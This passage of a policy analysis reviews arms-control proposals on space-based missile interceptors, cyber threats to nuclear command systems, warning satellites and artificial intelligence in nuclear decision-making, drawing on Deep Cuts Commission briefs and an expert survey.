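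A full Golden Dome system could need thousands of interceptors in orbit (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, and a long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so at any moment most of the interceptors would be too far away to reach the missile in time. Analysts told Albon that cheaper rockets would not solve the cost problem, because the interceptors themselves are the main expense (Albon 2025, *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*).

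If it worked, such a system would threaten Russia's deterrent more than the interceptors in Alaska do. It would hit a missile before the missile released its warheads, decoys or glider, so one hit would destroy them all. Russia could respond by launching many missiles at once from a small area, which might exhaust the few satellites in range. It could also rely more on Poseidon, which travels under water, where the satellites could not hit it.

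The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes narrower aims than Trump promised in 2019. One is to defend against decapitation, a strike that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Russia and China are the most likely sources of such a strike on Washington, so this aim will hardly reassure them.

Thousands of interceptors would make a cap of 125 meaningless. Under the hypothetical combined ceiling of 1,600 warheads and interceptors, a country with 1,600 interceptors could keep no warheads. Negotiators could choose to count only the satellites within range of a launch site at one time, but they would have to agree on that number. A ban is still the simplest option, but the United States would now have to give up a program to accept one.

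### How to bring new technologies into talks

For years the United States mainly wanted to discuss nuclear warheads, while Russia wanted to include missile defense and other non-nuclear systems. In the Deep Cuts Commission's Issue Brief 13, *Russian-U.S. Strategic Stability Talks* (2020), Baklitskiy, Sarah Bidgood and Oliver Meier proposed to get past this disagreement by having negotiators work on four tracks at once: long-range offensive weapons, shorter-range weapons, space and missile defense, and measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Space and missile defense belong together because an interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can also hit a satellite.

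Talks on each track would proceed independently, so a dispute on one would not block agreement on another. The paper acknowledged that this would work only up to a point, since Russia was unlikely to cut its missiles while US defenses grew.

The table compares that plan with the commission's later proposals.

| Document | Technologies it names for talks | Who would negotiate | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
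| Issue Brief 13, October 2020 | Hypersonic weapons, missile defense, anti-satellite weapons | US and Russia; possibly China on space and missile defense | Open; separate agreements as each track advances |
| Deep Cuts Commission statement, June 2021 | Hypersonic weapons, missile defense, new types of nuclear weapons | US and Russia, with an invitation to other nuclear powers | A successor to New START; a declared halt to developing new nuclear capabilities |
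| Deep Cuts Commission statement, December 2021 | Hypersonic weapons, long-range missile defense | US and Russia, with others later | Verifiable limits on offensive weapons; limits on interceptors or at least disclosure of plans |
| Issue Brief 19, December 2025 | AI, cyber, space systems, missile defense, nuclear-powered weapons | Mainly US and Russia, with China, France and Britain voicing their interests | A treaty for deployed strategic weapons; mostly political commitments for new technologies |
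| Deep Cuts Commission statement, February 2026 | Missile defense | US and Russia | Voluntary respect for the old limits; "understandings" on missile defense |

The governments came closest to this agenda in 2021. Nine days after the June statement, Biden and Putin agreed on the Strategic Stability Dialogue and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, as the commission had urged. *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups* (Bugos, 2021) reported that both delegations called the September round "intensive and substantive". The dialogue also covered the risks of space and cyber technologies, according to Russia Matters, a US website on US-Russian relations.

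None of this shows that the commission changed anyone's mind. The declaration repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's wording, Russia had long wanted to discuss missile defense, and the two governments had already set up a working group on space in 2020. They last met in the dialogue in January 2022, and the talks produced no limits on any new technology.

Young Deep Cuts' *Focusing the Message* (2021) likewise proposed a broad set of linked agreements, with missile defense among its priorities. During the crisis over Ukraine, commission members suggested that Russia inspect NATO's missile defense sites in Romania and Poland while NATO visited the sites of a disputed Russian cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., German, Russian Experts Outline Plan for Defusing Russia-NATO Crisis*. Working Paper 14 had earlier proposed a similar idea.

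By December 2025 the question was what could be agreed without a treaty. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva 2025), the commission's Issue Brief 19, proposed matching the type of agreement to the type of weapon. A binding treaty could cover deployed strategic weapons, because the United States and Russia know how to count and inspect them. For AI and cyber operations, the brief suggested political commitments, such as keeping a human involved in decisions, shared definitions and contacts between the two militaries. For space, it suggested keep-out zones around the satellites that warn of attack.

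Political commitments are quicker to make than treaties, and in the United States they don't need a two-thirds Senate vote, but their record is mixed. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow withdrew many short-range nuclear weapons through unilateral pledges. The pledges included no verification, and Washington later accused Moscow of not keeping all of them. Commitments on AI would be even harder to verify, since satellites can count launchers but can't inspect software.

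Fella and colleagues also suggested a modest exchange in which Washington could reaffirm a sentence from New START's preamble acknowledging the link between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia could accept binding limits on Burevestnik and Poseidon. The US reaffirmation would impose no restrictions, and Golden Dome would make it harder for Moscow to believe.

The February 2026 statement asked for less on new technologies, and the US government did not accept its main request, to keep New START's limits. Weaver (2025), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, had argued against extending them because the United States may soon face two rivals with nuclear arsenals the size of its own and could not verify Russian compliance. His objection about verification would apply more strongly to a political pledge on AI. A US-Russian agreement on missile defense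 might help with the separate problem of China's growing arsenal, since Beijing worries about the same interceptors.

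## Cyber operations, AI and satellites: what scenarios and expert judgment show

A cyberattack might keep a missile from launching, so interceptors are not the only way to stop one. Andrew Futter, a nuclear policy scholar at the University of Leicester, wrote an early issue brief for the commission on cyber threats to nuclear weapons. According to IFSH's *New Publication* notice, he warned that hackers might break into nuclear command facilities, compromise warning or firing systems, or even cause a launch. He thought the United States and Russia were especially exposed because their nuclear forces are large, varied and on high alert. According to the Deep Cuts Project's summary of the brief, cyber threats make each country less sure that its weapons are secure and would work, and create weaknesses that a third party might exploit.

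In *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, published by the Arms Control Association, Futter argued that making cyberattacks part of US missile defense would almost certainly undermine strategic stability with Russia and strain the balance with China. Russia can count the interceptor silos in Alaska, but it has no comparable way to count cyber capabilities.

Nobody has publicly documented a cyberattack on a nuclear power's command system during a war with another nuclear power, so arguments about what would happen rest on scenarios and expert judgment.

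### Secret capabilities and overconfidence

*“Hacking” Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Kier, Rand and Thies 2022), the young commission's Policy Brief 4, works through several such scenarios for nuclear command and control. This covers the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. Both countries are replacing old equipment with digital systems. One US command system ran on floppy disks until 2019, and nearly nine in ten planned US nuclear modernization programs include some new digital parts. A Pentagon advisory board warned in 2013 that it may be impossible to make such complex parts without flaws.

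Governments can display missiles to deter a rival, but they have to hide cyber capabilities, because the rival would fix any weakness it learned about. Each side may therefore know about weaknesses in the other's command system but not in its own. Kier and colleagues, drawing on the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, argued that both sides could then overestimate their strength.

In the two-country example, 30 of B's missiles survive A's first strike. Suppose A's officers believe they can secretly stop 20 of those missiles from launching. The officers then expect only 10 warheads in return, fewer than the 20 that A fears. B's officers believe they can do the same to A's missiles. Neither side can reveal its advantage without losing it, so both enter a crisis expecting the other to back down.

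If B then discovers an intrusion, its confidence may turn to fear. B does not know what else A has compromised, and at first may be unable to tell an attack from a technical fault.

The overconfidence argument assumes that leaders would trust a capability they have never used. A cautious leader might not, because being wrong about ten missiles would mean ten more nuclear explosions at home. Secrecy could make some leaders reckless and others careful, and the scenario can't show which effect would be stronger.

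### Systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces

Russia, the United States and several other nuclear powers use some of the same command and communications systems for conventional and nuclear forces. A cyberattack meant to gain an advantage in a regional war could therefore damage the other side's ability to control its nuclear weapons, even if the attacker chose only conventional targets, such as air defenses, to avoid nuclear escalation.

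Suppose NATO disables a Russian communications network to slow down Russia's air defenses, and the same network carries nuclear orders. Kier and colleagues took from the nuclear policy scholar James Acton three ways in which this could escalate:

- **A closing window for limiting damage.** Russia may plan to destroy some of its opponent's nuclear weapons if the war turns nuclear. If its leaders expect their network to get worse, they may conclude that this will soon be impossible and escalate while they still can, for example by attacking anti-satellite weapons deep inside the opponent's territory.
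- **A misread warning.** Russian leaders may take the failure of the network as a sign that a nuclear attack is coming. They then escalate to deter the attack or to reduce the harm it would do.
- **Crisis instability.** Russian leaders may fear that they are losing their ability to retaliate and come under pressure to strike first.

Kier and colleagues noted that the attacker would gain little in any of these cases unless it followed the cyber operation with a physical attack. The danger is greatest for missiles in silos.

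Official policy makes these paths more plausible. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. Russia included a similar condition in its 2020 nuclear deterrence principles. But such statements are also meant to deter attacks, so they are weak evidence of what either government would do.

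*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares theories like these with research on how people and governments behave. Most of the theoretical work suggests that cyber operations make nuclear use more likely. But studies of past cyber incidents, conventional wars, war games and survey experiments have found little evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. This may be partly because cyber operations have limited physical effects and arouse weaker emotions. The studies are good evidence that most cyberattacks do not lead to war, though attacks on nuclear command during a war could be an exception. Acton's scenarios can show that such an escalation is possible and where governments might interrupt it, but not how likely it is.

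The article also hypothesizes that separating nuclear networks from conventional ones, the obvious remedy, makes inadvertent escalation less likely but can make a deliberate first strike more tempting. If a separate nuclear network depends on a few large hubs, an attacker can be more certain of what it is hitting and how much damage it will do. The safest design, a separate network with many small nodes and alternative routes, is also the least efficient and most expensive. A government that pays for separation but not for the additional nodes and routes might make a first strike more tempting.

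### Restraint or approval from the top

Kier and colleagues wanted the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to jointly acknowledge that cyber operations could lead to nuclear war, and to promise restraint. They also wanted the five to discuss specific scenarios so that each could better predict how the others would react.

The brief proposed regular consultations between the United States and Russia that would include the military staff responsible for cyber operations and nuclear command. They could begin by comparing how each side assesses an operation's risks before approving it. In 2013 the two countries had set up a working group, a system for notifying each other of serious cyber incidents and a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin. Cooperation stalled after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 but resumed in 2021. The brief appeared in January 2022,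 a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the hopes it expressed for further talks were soon out of date.

Kier and colleagues also proposed that the five powers assure one another that only a head of state or government could approve a cyber operation against nuclear command systems or systems shared with conventional forces. They did not want to rule out such operations entirely. If a country were certain that a nuclear attack was imminent and could prevent it by cyber and other means, a promise not to try would hardly be credible.

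The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) went further, calling on the United States and Russia not to interfere with each other's nuclear weapons, command and warning systems in peacetime or periods of increased tension. The pledge would also cover systems shared with conventional forces, and it would rule out spying, which the victim might mistake for preparation for an attack. The report grew out of talks among nongovernmental US and Russian experts, who did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

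The two proposals have more in common than this suggests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also wanted the officials who can authorize nuclear use to approve any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's deterrent. Its pledge did not expressly extend to war. They differ mainly on whether a government should keep a last-resort option.

That option creates a risk even if nobody uses it. A government would probably have to prepare it in peacetime, and the other side might discover the preparations and fear an attack. Its benefit depends on leaders being certain that a nuclear attack is coming, yet Kier and colleagues themselves warned that leaders in such a crisis might act on unconfirmed information. If the leaders were wrong, their operation could look like the start of a first strike.

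The Nuclear Threat Initiative admitted that the pledge might be impossible to verify. Giving up spying on nuclear command systems could also deprive leaders of very valuable evidence in a crisis that the other side is not preparing to launch, although the Initiative argued that they would lose little. In a conventional war, armed forces would also be reluctant to spare shared systems that help the enemy fight.

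Complete restraint is therefore the better rule for peacetime, while requiring approval from the top is more realistic once a war has begun. Either government could adopt both rules without the other's agreement. The approval rule would work only if officers recognized that a target also serves nuclear forces. This is a good reason to hold the military consultations that Kier and colleagues wanted.

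### Decide under attack

Kier and colleagues also proposed that both countries move from launch under attack to *decide under attack*, a change that does not depend on trusting the other side. A president would still choose a response while the attack appeared to be under way, but could have the armed forces carry it out only after warheads had exploded. If none did, the president could cancel the order.

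This would protect against false alarms from any cause. Cyber threats strengthen the case for it because they create new sources of false alarms and can make leaders more likely to believe them. Officers who think someone has broken into their command system may already expect an attack when an ambiguous signal appears.

The drawback is that some missiles would be lost before they could be launched. In the two-country example, B would have only 30 left, too few to get past A's defense and do the damage A fears. A country that depends on silos would therefore be taking a serious risk.

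The United States and Russia are in a better position. US submarines can hide at sea, and Russia has many missiles on mobile launchers. Kier and colleagues estimate that 45 percent of deployed US warheads are on silo-based missiles, which looks too high. The 400 US silo-based missiles carried one warhead each at the time, for a total of about a quarter of New START's 1,550-warhead limit. The lower figure strengthens their argument, since the United States would lose less by waiting.

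The order to cancel is a harder problem because it would have to travel through the same command system that an intruder might have compromised. It would be safer if the original order took effect only after several independent sources had confirmed nuclear explosions. The communications needed for retaliation would also have to survive the attack.

Kier and colleagues considered this change more achievable than taking missiles off alert altogether, a step that James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, had supported. They accepted that the change might make a nuclear war more destructive in return for making one less likely. That trade is reasonable for a country with enough submarines or mobile missiles, even if the risk from cyberattacks is small.

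### Threats to warning satellites

Commission papers discuss attacks on warning satellites only briefly. Kier and colleagues listed these satellites among the systems the United States is digitizing and noted that a compromised warning system might fail to report an attack. Fella and colleagues suggested keep-out zones around the satellites and thought a multilateral treaty might help prevent an arms race in space. A keep-out zone would make another satellite's approach suspicious, but it would not stop a ground-launched missile or a cyber operation.

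In the Deep Cuts Commission's example of a Russian attack on Minot, the first warning without these satellites would come from radar, eight minutes later for a reentry vehicle and 17 minutes later for a glide vehicle. The US rule requiring two kinds of sensor would then prevent a launch under attack. Replacing the radar confirmation with a second infrared signal would make satellites even more attractive targets.

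Missing signals are dangerous, and so are false ones. Besides the two-sensor rule, one safeguard would be to ask the other side what it has launched. In June 2000 the US and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint center in Moscow where officers from both countries would share missile launch data around the clock. Disputes over taxes, liability and US missile defense kept it from opening, and an attempt to revive it in 2009 also failed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggested a virtual center instead, which might avoid some of these disputes and could include China. Such a center could help explain a test or a space launch, but in a war neither side would have much reason to believe the other's data.

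### Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

AI appears only in passing in the commission's recent work, chiefly in the political commitments that Fella and colleagues proposed in 2025. The recommendations published with their brief mention only "emerging technologies", not AI specifically. The commission's February 2026 statement mentions neither AI nor satellites, though its call for talks on "other challenges to strategic stability" could cover both. Kier and colleagues did not discuss AI in 2022.

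The Arms Control Association, the commission's American partner, has gone further under its own name. Its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) argues that introducing AI into nuclear operations without constraints will raise the risk of nuclear war. The warning covers planning and communications as well as the decision to launch. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), added that AI is arriving as the United States, Russia and China are modernizing their arsenals and seeking "more usable" nuclear weapons for regional wars.

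There is wide agreement that a machine should not make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any such decision (Ford, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*). Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) said in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

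A human can make the final decision and still depend on AI for most of the information behind it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* therefore argues that governments should also examine the conventional sensors, intelligence systems and networks that feed into nuclear decisions. Its examples include image recognition in Project Maven, a US military AI program, and language models that help staff analyze a mission. Suppose image recognition mistakes ordinary trucks for missile launchers, and a language model then summarizes the sightings as preparations for an attack. A president who raises the alert level in response has kept the promise of human control but acted on two errors that reinforced each other.

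This resembles the problem of shared command systems, because a tool that nobody regards as nuclear can affect a nuclear decision. The Arms Control Association's argument differs on this point from that of Peters, who wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts might escalate. Such studies could reveal dangers that planners have missed, but they could also give a mistaken forecast too much authority, especially if officers consult the model during a crisis. Separating peacetime research from crisis advice would reduce that risk, but only if officers kept them separate under pressure.

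### What thirty experts expected

AI looks less uniformly dangerous in a survey that the Hamburg institute ran outside the commission. For *Negative Multiplicity* (2022), Favaro, Renic and Kühn asked 30 specialists in autumn 2021 to assess military uses of twelve technologies. The experts rated how close the United States, Russia and China were to deploying each technology and forecast how close they would be in 2030 and 2040. They then scored its likely effects on arms race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles, such as protecting civilians, from zero to five. The questionnaire had 54 questions per technology, some requiring written answers. An algorithm grouped the technologies by their scores, and the researchers interviewed experts about the results.

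The experts expected all three countries to be able to deploy all twelve technologies by 2040. They judged six technologies harmful under all three headings: AI in weapons, AI in cyber operations, AI in information warfare, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons and directed energy weapons such as lasers. They judged anti-satellite weapons and AI-enhanced information warfare especially harmful to crisis stability. AI for command, intelligence and surveillance was the only technology they expected to improve arms race stability. They also expected it to improve crisis stability by giving leaders a clearer picture of events.

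That last result does not refute the Arms Control Association's warning. AI might usually improve a leader's information and still produce a rare combination of errors with terrible consequences, which an average score can hide.

The survey's results are also less reliable than a panel of 30 would suggest, because experts could skip questions and technologies. The researchers looked for people able to assess at least five of the twelve technologies. They collected roughly 8,000 scores, or about 14 answers per scored question for each technology, which is less than half the panel.

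The choice of questions may also have affected the results. Most questions about effects came in pairs, one about how far a technology might help and one about how far it might harm. Seven were unpaired, including those about whether a technology could enable a disarming first strike or challenge existing treaties. Depending on how the researchers combined the scores, these seven could have made the overall results more negative. Synthetic biology was rated good for crisis stability even though its possible uses include new pathogens, and the score alone doesn't explain why.

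Favaro and colleagues cited research showing that forecasts are more accurate for technologies with physical effects than for those that process information, and that experts have predicted AI progress poorly. Their own survey predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the spread of today's large language models, so its AI forecasts are among its least reliable results.

The survey is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for settling questions that can be answered by calculation. The technologies that the panel rated most harmful have little in common technically, so a government that studies each one separately could miss their combined effects. The panel rated hypersonic weapons as bad for crisis stability, but the calculations in the commission's later brief deserve more weight than the survey on glider flight times. No similar calculation can predict how a president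 would react to an unexplained failure in the command system.
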